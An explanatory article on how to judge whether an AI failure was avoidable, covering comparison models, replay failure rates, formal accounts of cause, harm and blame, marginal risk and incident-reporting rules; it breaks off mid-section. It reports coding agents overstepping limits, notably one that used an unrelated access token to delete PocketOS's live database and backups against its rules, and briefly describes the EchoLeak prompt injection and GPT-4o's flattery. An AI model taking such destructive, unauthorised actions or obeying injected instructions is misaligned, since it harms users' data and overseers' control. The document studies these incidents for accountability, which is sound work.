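# Judging whether an AI failure was avoidable: choosing the safer model to compare with

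## What it means to say a better model would not have failed

After an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm, people often say that a better model would not have done it. This claim is a counterfactual, which compares what happened with what some other system would have done in the same situation. Investigators and courts consider a version of this claim whenever they ask whether a failure was avoidable, and the answer depends heavily on which other system they have in mind.

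Such a failure is usually called an AI incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives the definition adopted by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. An incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard. The definition of an incident does not depend on whether anybody could have prevented the event.

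Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows reported AI incidents rising from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, using a database whose editors review each submission by hand. The OECD's monitor, which gathers cases automatically from the news, recorded 435 in January 2026 alone. Both counts depend on what journalists and others choose to report.

The claim that a better model would not have failed came up almost word for word in a case from April 2026. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, was using Cursor, a coding tool running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor works as an agent, so it can run commands and use login keys as well as write text. On 24 April, the agent had a problem with its credentials while working in a staging environment, a test copy of the software. It found an access token (a digital key) in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage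 volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live database and its backups. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that he expected vendors to reply "well, you should have used a better model," and that his answer was "We did."

The AI Incident Database lists the deletion as Incident 1469. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) classes it as an incident because the loss of reservations and customer records harmed property and communities. Fortune (2025) reported an earlier case, in July 2025, in which an agent from the company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze meant to stop all changes. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* describes a later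 loss that postponed the broadcast.

Crane's answer works if the vendor means that PocketOS should have bought the top product, but it is weaker if the vendor means something else. Crane called Opus 4.6 the best because it was the most capable model and was in the most expensive tier, but neither capability nor price measures how often a model deletes databases.

### Versions, prompts and safeguards

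A language model is a large set of numbers, fixed by training, and a program that uses them to produce text. A model version is one such set, sold under a name like Claude Opus 4.6. A developer that keeps an unchanged copy, called a snapshot, can run that version again later. Users rarely use a version on its own, because the company behind the product connects it to tools and filters and starts each request with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually don't see.

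The prompt alone can change how well a version works. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, to shorten its output. According to InfoQ (2026), the instruction capped text between tool calls at 25 words and final responses at 100. Weeks of internal testing had found no regressions, or cases that an older version got right and a newer one gets wrong. Broader tests then found a 3% drop in quality for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code was therefore a different system on 17 April than on 15 April, although its name had not changed.

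The "deployed model" is the exact system that failed, including its version, instructions, tools and filters. The "comparison model" is the real or hypothetical system that supposedly would have behaved better.

A safeguard is a measure added without retraining the model, such as an instruction, a filter, a limit on permissions or a confirmation step. Some safeguards restrict a model much more than others. PocketOS had written safety rules into its project, and Cursor's system prompt had its own, but the agent still deleted a volume. In text it produced afterwards, the agent quoted a rule against destructive git commands (git tracks changes to code) and conceded that deleting a volume was far worse. Crane concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", and that enforcement belongs in the token system and in the cloud provider's handling of destructive requests.

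Removing a safeguard also creates a different deployed model. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced antisemitic messages and praised Hitler shortly after an update that, according to Stanford HAI, relaxed its safety filters.

### Why the same prompt can end differently

A model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software draws one of them. Two runs from the same prompt can therefore produce different text. Outputs still vary when developers set a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token.

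Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which an open model, Qwen3-235B, answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at token 103, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

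The main cause was traffic on the server. A server handles requests in batches, whose size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Batch size affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order gives a slightly different sum, and this occasionally changes which token scores highest. Gond, Kamath and colleagues give the same explanation in *LLM-42*. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, however, the best deterministic set-up took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26.

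Each step an agent takes builds on the one before, so a one-word difference early on can lead to a different command. A failure is therefore one of many outcomes the same system could have produced from the same starting point. The comparison should use the failure rate, the share of repeated runs in which the system fails, written pS for the deployed model and pC for the comparison model. Investigators can estimate this rate with a replay, in which they restore the situation before the failure and run a system forward from it, usually many times.

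### An invented deletion

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent doing routine maintenance deletes a customer's database. Investigators restore the state from just before the deletion and run several AI systems from that point, 100 times each.

| System | Deletions in 100 replays | Reduction from the deployed model's 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed model, unchanged | 30 | none |
| Median of five rival models | 28 | 2 (7%) |
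| Best of the five rivals | 5 | 25 (83%) |
| Deployed model with a confirmation step | 2 | 28 (93%) |
| Version retrained without a suspect data set | 12 | 18 (60%) |
| Previous version | 20 | 10 (33%) |

The rivals are same-date models, which are other developers' models that were available when the deployed model failed or was released. The confirmation step is a safeguard that requires the system to get a person's approval before it deletes anything. The retrained version comes from an ablated training run, in which the developer repeats the training with one ingredient removed or changed to see its effect. The previous version is the developer's model that the deployed model replaced. People also compare a system with an ideal agent, such as a perfectly attentive human. The table has no row for that comparison because the ideal agent's failure rate comes from a standard that somebody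 sets.

The top row is a placebo replay, which changes nothing and shows how often the outcome differs by chance. The deployed model leaves the database alone in 70 of the 100 runs, so even the model that failed "would not have done this" more often than not. A single run in which another model avoids the failure is therefore almost no evidence that it is safer, since a model with a failure rate of 28% passes a single trial 72 times in 100.

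Comparison with the median rival makes the deletion look like an ordinary risk of using agents at that date, because chance could easily explain the difference between 30 and 28 deletions. The deployed model made six times as many deletions as the best rival, which makes it look much less safe. Comparison with the previous version suggests that an update made things worse, and comparison with the retrained version suggests that the training data contributed. The confirmation step removes nearly the whole problem without changing the model. A lawyer for the developer would cite the median rival and a lawyer for the customer would cite the best one, both accurately.

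### What the sentence leaves open

The claim "a better model would not have done this" leaves five things unspecified: the comparison model, the date, what is held fixed, the financial cost and loss of usefulness, and the margin. The table shows how much the verdict depends on the choice of comparison model, but the other four can also change it.

Whether a better model would have avoided a failure depends on the date of the comparison, because models improve quickly. A speaker might mean the best model at the time of the failure, at the time of the deployed model's release, or at the time of speaking. These can be three different models, since versions change every few months. When Anthropic re-created one of its own security incidents in simulation, the model involved took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. That gap is evidence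 of improvement, but it doesn't show that anyone could have used the newer models when the incident happened.

The comparison also depends on what stays the same when one model replaces another. The invented agent had certain files, a certain system prompt and a key that could delete the database. If the best rival's five deletions came from a set-up in which the agent usually had no such key, the figure would mostly reflect the missing key. Holding everything fixed also has a drawback, because a system prompt written for one model may work badly with another. Someone choosing between products wants to see each rival with its normal prompt and permissions, while someone asking whether the model itself was at fault wants everything else to be identical.

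A safer model may also be less useful or more expensive. An agent that refuses every instruction never deletes a database, so a low failure rate means little unless one knows how much ordinary work the system still does. The confirmation step in the example interrupts a person at every deletion, including the many that the customer wanted. The retrained version needs another training run and may lack useful abilities that the suspect data would have taught. Money was not the obstacle at PocketOS, which was already paying for the top tier, but a safer model that costs ten times as much is a less practical alternative than one at the same price.

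Almost any two systems will differ a little, so someone has to choose how much lower the comparison model's failure rate must be, preferably before seeing the results. If the rate must be at least ten percentage points lower, the previous version in the example just qualifies, with 20 deletions against 30. If the rate must be cut by half, the previous version does not qualify, but the retrained version, with 12 deletions, still does.

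With these choices made, "avoidable" has a usable meaning. A failure is avoidable, relative to a named comparison model at a stated date, if that model would have made it less likely by a stated margin m:

pS − pC ≥ m

In the invented case, an investigator can therefore say that the deletion was avoidable by 28 percentage points, relative to the same model with a confirmation step on the day it happened. The wording is clumsy, but another investigator can check the claim, and can object to the choice of comparison without disputing the numbers.

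### Behaviour, harm and availability

Even a precise version of the sentence combines three questions: whether another system would have behaved differently, whether that would have prevented the harm, and whether the developer could have had that system.

Replays test whether a different model would behave differently, but harm also depends on the systems that carry out the model's actions. In the PocketOS case, the agent sent a deletion command through Railway's programming interface. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that such requests ran immediately and could not be undone, whereas deletions made in Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. If the interface had worked like the dashboard, PocketOS could have reversed the same command. Railway has since added the delay to the interface. A different model might also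 behave differently and still leave the customer no better off, for example by leaving the volume alone but overwriting the customer records while trying to fix the same problem.

It also matters which harm one means. Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as it confirmed to Live Science (*'I violated every principle I was given'*). The permanent loss that Crane feared did not happen, though no change of model prevented it. The outage did happen, and on that Saturday rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were. Harm and blame both have stricter definitions, which call for different comparisons.

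Whether the developer could have had the safer system depends first on who counts as the developer. Anthropic trained the model, Cursor built the agent around it, Railway ran the interface that carried out the deletion, and PocketOS chose the tools and kept the token on file. Each had different options. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all and that nothing warned PocketOS how much this one could do. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating one did not make the right choice obvious. On either account, Railway could have had a safer arrangement, since its dashboard already had the 48-hour delay. Crane blamed Railway's architecture more than the agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026).

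Others have also looked for the remedy outside the model. In March 2026, a Claude Code agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a site run by the developer Alexey Grigorev. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, none of the precautions Grigorev took afterwards involved changing the agent.

In the invented case, the customer could have bought the best rival model, but the developer of the deployed model could not have shipped a competitor's product. The developer could have added the confirmation step or kept selling the previous version. It could have retrained the model without the suspect data only if, before the deletion, it had reason to suspect that data.

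## Cause, harm and blame each need a different comparison

Suppose that every rival model in the invented case had also deleted the database in all 100 replays. The developer could truthfully say that buying a competitor's model would not have saved the database, and the customer could truthfully reply that the deployed model destroyed the customer's records. The developer is comparing the deployed model with its rivals, while the customer is comparing the deleted database with an intact one. Philosophers and computer scientists have formally defined cause, harm and blame, and each definition compares the actual event with something different.

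### Causes with a backup

Lawyers and philosophers usually start with the but-for test, under which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test works for a simple deletion. The database would still exist if the agent had not run the command, so the command caused the loss.

The but-for test fails when something else would have produced the same outcome. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) retells a standard example, which philosophers call a case of preemption. Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, but Billy was waiting with his own rock and would have thrown it if she had not. The bottle would have broken either way, so by this test Suzy's throw did not cause it to break, even though she plainly broke it.

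A related problem is overdetermination, where several causes act together and fewer would have been enough to produce the outcome. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mining company can argue that its own precautions would have made no difference. Courts in some jurisdictions drop the but-for test in such cases and hold every company liable.

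Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl repaired the test by holding some facts fixed. Under a later version of their definition, an event caused an outcome if both happened and changing the event would have changed the outcome while some set of other facts stayed as they actually were. If that set is empty, this is the but-for test. A further condition excludes irrelevant parts of the cause. In Suzy's case, Billy did not throw. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. At the mines, preventing the disease would require removing four of the five exposures, so each exposure is part of a cause.

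Legal theorists have a similar tool, the NESS test, which counts a condition as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. Any two mines form a sufficient set, and each is necessary to its pair, so each mine counts as a cause. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for tracing harm in groups of AI agents, adopts this test.

Rival models are in Billy's position because none of them touched the customer's database. If we hold that fixed and remove the deployed model's command, the database survives. The deployed model therefore caused the loss, even if every rival would have done the same.

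### Harm as a shortfall from a default

On the most common account of harm, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. This account has the same trouble with backups, and under it some failures to benefit also count as harms. If Batman thinks of giving Robin golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than he would have been, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. To separate harming from failing to benefit, we have to specify a default, which is the situation we compare the person's actual situation with.

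Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, make the default an action. For outcomes that one can list, their formula for the harm done is:

h = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here a is the action taken, x the circumstances, y the outcome and ā the default action. U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. Y_ā is the outcome the default action would have produced, and the sum runs over its possible values y*. Each possible outcome contributes its probability, given what actually happened, multiplied by the utility the person lost relative to it. Outcomes that would have left the person worse off contribute zero, so they cannot offset the harm.

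The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% recovery rate, but doctors prefer treatment 1. If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 does no harm, because everyone who dies after it would have died without it. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated.

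Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever is asking. For a drug's side effects, they compare with no treatment. If guidelines require a treatment and a doctor gives nothing, they compare with giving that treatment, so the doctor's omission counts as harm. A passing stranger who also does nothing causes no harm, because the stranger has no duty to treat.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, instead define the default as a level of utility, d, for the outcome. An action harms someone if the outcome's utility for them is below d and the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. They use Halpern's definition of causation, so people aren't excused because a backup would have caused the same outcome. They base d on background expectations but give no general method for setting it. For example, a diner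 who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) measure harm by subtracting the actual utility from the default utility d or from the utility of the better alternative, whichever is lower. They conclude that treatment 1 harms the 16% of patients who die after it but would have survived treatment 2, and that treatment 2 harms all of the 20% it kills, including people the disease would have killed anyway.

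Each group has criticised the other's default. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a doctor who prescribes the standard drug, to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If the standard drug is the default action, the formula used by Richens and colleagues gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the harm is zero only because the drug is being compared with itself, and that comparing it with no treatment gives the expected verdict. They also object that Beckers and colleagues in effect compare every action with the best one available, whereas doctors call a weaker drug less beneficial, not harmful. This objection also applies to AI products. If the default is complete success, any other product's failure counts as harm whenever the best product on the market would have avoided it.

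### The deletion under both definitions

In this example, an intact database has a utility of 1 and a deleted one has a utility of 0. If the default is to leave the database alone, the harm of the invented deletion is 1 under both definitions.

The two definitions give different results when the developer proposes a rival model as the default. If the rival would certainly have deleted the database too, Richens and colleagues' formula gives zero harm. If it only might have, the harm depends on the probability that it would have averted this deletion, which is harder to establish than its failure rate. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the developer could at most argue for a lower default utility, d. The median rival left the database intact in 72 of 100 replays, so its expected utility is 0.72. Setting d to 0.72 reduces the harm from 1 to 0.72 but doesn't eliminate it, because a deleted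 database still has a utility below d.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its expected utility minus that of the default. With the utilities above, pS − pC is therefore expected harm minus expected benefit. The two-point gap between the deployed model and the median rival could mean that, out of 100 databases, the deployed model destroys two that the rival would have left intact. It could equally mean that the deployed model destroys 20 such databases but leaves intact 18 that the rival would have destroyed. Customers might see these as very different products, just as doctors distinguish the two treatments.

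The definitions also disagree about harm that is later repaired. In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve then gives him the same amount out of pity. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, Alice does not harm Bob if the default utility is his starting position, because he ends up back there. Richens and colleagues can count the theft as harm by using a version of their formula that leaves out Eve's reaction. The recovery of PocketOS's records was a similar repair, although nobody could reverse the outage.

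Whether a system caused harm also depends on which alternatives are considered. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, although its design allows the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. Doing nothing would have injured him more seriously, so if that was the only alternative, the manufacturer can say that the car did not "strictly" harm him. Bob claims that he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and alerting him counts as an alternative, the car did strictly harm him. Similarly, a developer can defend a model by comparing it only with rival models, and a customer can respond that adding the confirmation step was also an alternative.

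### Blame depends on beliefs and costs

Someone can cause harm without deserving blame, for instance because nobody could have foreseen it or because preventing it would have cost too much. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner build both considerations into a degree of blameworthiness. For an action a, an alternative a′ and a bad outcome φ, it is:

max{0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′)} × (N − max{c(a′) − c(a), 0}) / N

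The first factor is how much the alternative would have lowered the probability of the outcome. The second reduces blame when the alternative has a higher cost, c. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and the larger it is, the less cost reduces blame. The overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value among the available alternatives. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, the first factor is 1, but the second can reduce the blame to nearly zero.

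The probabilities are those from before the action. They normally reflect what the agent believed, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also allow for what the agent ought to have believed. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug to a heart patient without reading the drug's warning. The doctor sincerely thought the drug was safe, but the right probability is the one that someone who had read the warning would have assigned.

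In the invented case, suppose that ordinary testing would have shown the developer the same failure rates as the later replays. The costs below are also invented, with N set at 10.

| Developer's alternative | Fall in probability of deletion | Extra cost | Blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the confirmation step | 0.28 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Keep selling the previous version | 0.10 | 3 | 0.07 |
| Retrain without the suspect data | 0.18 | 8 | 0.04 |

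The developer's degree of blameworthiness is 0.25, which comes from the confirmation step. Raising N to 100 would raise the figure for retraining from 0.04 to 0.17, so the ranking can depend on how much we think cost excuses people. Beliefs matter even more. If the developer had good reason to think that the agent deleted a database once in 1,000 such situations, no alternative could score above 0.001. If nobody had reason to suspect the data set, retraining would score about zero, whatever the replays showed afterwards.

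The table omits the best rival because only the customer could have chosen it. Choosing it would have cut the probability of deletion by 0.25, so the customer may share the blame if it could have known the figures. If every rival always deletes the database, as in the opening example, switching would not have helped, so the customer cannot be blameworthy for its choice of model. The developer's figure is still 0.25 in that case, because the confirmation step was still available.

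Each person's blame can also shrink when many people do the same thing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who all overfish until the stocks collapse. Each fisherman is part of the cause, but if he justifiably believed that the others would overfish anyway, he would have expected his own restraint to change little, and his blameworthiness is low. The group, treated as a single agent, has a degree of blameworthiness close to 1.

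### Marginal risk compares two worlds

AI developers face the fishermen's problem when they decide whether to release a model. Many of them use marginal risk, which compares a world with the model to a world without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for applying this comparison to open models, whose weights anyone can download. It defines marginal risk as how much these models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search. Across seven kinds of misuse, the paper found that most past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with such baselines.

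Marginal risk concerns how a release decision affects everyone, so it can be small even when the model causes many failures. Suppose 1,000 customers adopt the invented agent and each faces the situation that led to the deletion once. The agent causes 300 deletions, whatever the alternative was. If the customers would otherwise have used the median rival, the agent adds about 20 deletions to the 280 that would have happened anyway. If they would have used no agent, and no person would have deleted anything, it adds all 300.

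A strict version of marginal risk has the same flaw as the but-for test. Williams and colleagues quote Meta's 2025 safety framework, under which a model reaches the critical threshold only if a threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies each release a model sufficient for the same attack, neither model meets that condition.

According to Williams and colleagues, at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors by October 2025. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. Williams and colleagues reply that accidents, such as harmful health advice, tend to increase as more people use unsafe models, and that many small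 increases in risk can accumulate unnoticed. They add that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

Much of this dispute comes from the choice of which world to compare with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world with only 2023-level technology with one that already contains the most dangerous available models. Each new release can look safe compared with the second world while the total risk becomes unacceptable. However, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, argues that fixed historical standards, though clear and consistent, could handicap a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

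### Does the default hide a norm?

An investigator cannot determine by experiment which default to use, how heavily to weigh cost or which world to compare with. A critic can therefore say that these definitions only reproduce the norm that somebody chose beforehand. In the case of the waiter, the answer depends entirely on the local custom on tipping.

The philosopher Alastair Norcross accepts a strong form of this view and denies that there is any fundamental, non-comparative fact that an act harms a person. The only facts are about whether the act leaves the person worse off than a particular alternative would have, and context selects the alternative. Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, objects that tort law, among other things, needs a definite answer about whether an act harmed someone, and that on Norcross's view a person could truthfully call an act harmful one day and truthfully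 deny it the next. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, concedes that this sounds strange but does not think it refutes his account. An incident investigator can accept his position because a report can list several comparisons, but a court that has to award damages must choose one.

Some philosophers have looked for a default that avoids the choice. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a historical baseline, which compares the outcome with the past instead of with what would otherwise have happened. This works for the deletion, since the customer had its records a moment earlier. It works less well for the disease, because a drug that slows a patient's decline still leaves the patient worse off than before. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, consider various well-known attempts to specify the baseline "seriously problematic".

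Considering only causation may not remove the norm either. In the journal version of their paper, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) describe an officer with two soldiers, one of whom is a spy who will do the opposite of whatever the officer orders, so one of them will kill the victim whether or not the officer orders them to shoot. If he gives the order, he seems to have caused the death. If he doesn't, it seems much less plausible that he caused it, although the causal structure is the same. They suggest that a norm against ordering the shooting might explain the difference. A customer choosing between two models that would both delete the database is in a similar position, and people may disagree about whether the customer's choice caused the loss.

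Both groups who define harm see leaving the default open as an advantage, because it shows where people disagree. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital that reads brain scans with an AI system that is more accurate overall than humans. The system misses an operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family and the hospital may agree that a human would probably have saved this patient. The family compares the death with what a human reader would have achieved, but the hospital says that using the system was the best policy and that only outcomes possible under that policy count. They can then agree on the facts about the scan and still argue about whether the patient was entitled to a human reading.

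People can still choose a convenient norm even if they have to state it. Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues let a modeller tailor the result by leaving out some causal paths, and Richens and colleagues raise a similar objection to the choice of default utility. This is less of a concern when the default comes from a duty that existed before the failure. If the customer's contract had promised that the agent would ask before deleting anything, the deployed model with a confirmation step would be the natural comparison model, whichever side ran the replays.

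## How investigators judge avoidability from incident records

Investigators often cannot run a replay. The developer may have deleted the logs or retired the model version, and outsiders may have no access to the system as it was at the time of the failure. Investigators then read the incident record, pick a point where events could have gone differently, and judge whether the harm would still have happened.

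In July 1999, fuel sprayed from a filter on a generator aboard the bulk carrier *Nanticoke* and caught fire. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a chapter from a handbook on accident reporting, analyses the case with a method called multilinear events sequencing. The investigator records what happened and who or what did it, places these events on a timeline, and asks whether the earlier events were necessary and sufficient for each later one. Checking for necessity is the but-for test again. Without the leak there would have been no fire. Before the leak, a modification had removed grooves that helped the filter to seal, and an engineer had reused an old gasket because the ship carried no spares.

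The fire was therefore avoidable relative to a ship with spare gaskets, and perhaps also relative to one with an unmodified filter. Investigators could not tell from the record whether an exhaust manifold or a part called an indicator tap ignited the fuel. Reconstructions and experiments might have shown which, but investigators often lack the resources for them. According to the chapter, few studies have compared methods of this kind, and the two it names did not directly test how well the methods support causal analysis.

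### Causes of agent incidents, and the logs needed to find them

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) adapt this approach to AI agents. They borrow from methods that aviation investigators use to trace an accident from a pilot's error back to the organisation behind it, and sort possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors come from the agent's development and stay the same wherever people use it. They include the training data, the learning method, the system prompt and the scaffolding (the code that connects a model to its tools). In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that a combination of changes had caused the problem, although each had looked beneficial separately.

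Contextual factors are specific to a particular use, and include the task, the tools and the available information. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer support agent that usually gives good personalized advice but gives generic advice whenever a usage limit stops it from reading the customer's order history.

Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent does, and can occur in observation, understanding, decision-making or action. A coding agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code, or fail to realise that subscriptions need repeat billing. It might build its own card form when a safer ready-made one exists, or leave out error handling. The term describes behaviour and does not assume a human-like mind.

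The PocketOS deletion has possible causes in all three categories: the system prompt, the token and the agent's decision to delete a volume. Each suggests a different comparison model. An investigator who blames the prompt or the training might compare the agent with a model that had a better prompt or different training. One who blames the token might choose the same model with a token that had narrower permissions, and one who blames the decision might choose an ideal agent that would have decided well. Ezell and colleagues use their categories to generate hypotheses and do not give a rule for choosing among them.

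Investigators need records to test the hypotheses. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and of every other component, such as filters, with timestamps. They also ask for the exact version, the settings, a log of what changed in each version, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. Because much of this is private, an incident report could contain redacted logs, and investigators could request the full ones.

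The logs should include the reasoning that many models write out before they act. That reasoning can reveal a false assumption, but it does not always match the process that produced the action. The PocketOS agent's confession is even weaker evidence, because the agent wrote it after the deletion.

Many logs do not last long enough to be useful. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if they violated its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account.

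A flaw called EchoLeak shows what an investigator misses without logs. Hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. Public information shows that Copilot's defences did not catch the malicious email or the harmful output. It does not show whether the model mistook the attacker's instructions for the user's, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. A model that was better at telling users from attackers would help in the first case but perhaps not in the second. An investigator would need the logs or a rerun of the agent to tell which case it was. Some benchmarks check a diagnosis by rerunning the agent.

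### What developers have to report

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires more explanation than the American state laws do. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

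Measure 9.2 of the Code requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Each report must include the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and a root cause analysis. The analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and "the factors that contributed to their generation", including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

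The Code does not define "root cause" or prescribe a method for finding one. It has rules on reference models elsewhere, but Measure 9.2 does not require developers to consider how any other model would have behaved. A developer could satisfy the wording by reporting that a malicious email got past a filter, without considering whether a different model would have ignored the email.

The root cause analysis can also come late. The first report is due two to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm, and can leave the analysis out. The final report must include it, but is not due until 60 days after the incident is "resolved", meaning the developer has adopted corrective measures. Until then, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks. Developers must keep their documentation of the incident for at least five years, but this rule does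 not explicitly require them to keep a runnable snapshot of the model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires much less. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the state's reporting mechanism to cover four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lists the same four, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Neither list includes the cause, the model version or the logs.

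The deadlines also leave little time for serious analysis. Developers in California have 15 days, or 24 hours if they believe there is an imminent threat of death or injury, as CalMatters (2025) reported. New York generally allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident occurred, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. The limit is 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A New York developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

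Most failures will never be reported to either state. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the incidents that are reportable in California, which include losing control of a model if this causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer is also reportable if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", though a reader might ask what the increase is measured against. A deletion like PocketOS's would almost certainly not qualify.

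The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a June 2026 federal bill from Rep. Moran's office, would cover some cases in which only luck, or some other circumstance unrelated to the developer's safeguards, prevented serious harm. This test is explicitly counterfactual, since someone applying it has to imagine the same events without that circumstance.

### How far reviewers agree

The best evidence on whether such verdicts are reliable comes from medicine, where doctors have read the records of patients who died and judged whether better care would have saved them. In a 2001 study by Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer, published in *JAMA*, doctors wrote 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. The study excluded patients admitted only for comfort care.

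At first, the results resembled those of earlier studies. KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* reported that the doctors thought optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and that they rated 6% as probably or definitely preventable. But when one doctor blamed an error for a death, most of the other reviewers of that case almost always disagreed. After adjusting for this disagreement and for how ill the patients already were, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% of those who died would have lived for at least three months in good health with optimal care.

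Manaseki-Holland, Lilford, Hofer and colleagues (2016) reanalysed these reviews in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*. They estimated the reliability of a single review at 0.23, meaning that only 23% of the variation in ratings came from differences between the deaths, and the rest came from differences between reviewers and from inconsistency. Reliability was 0.27 in a second set of reviews, which covered 191 deaths in England and Wales.

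Averaging several independent reviews improves reliability. If one review has reliability r, the average of k reviews has reliability:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

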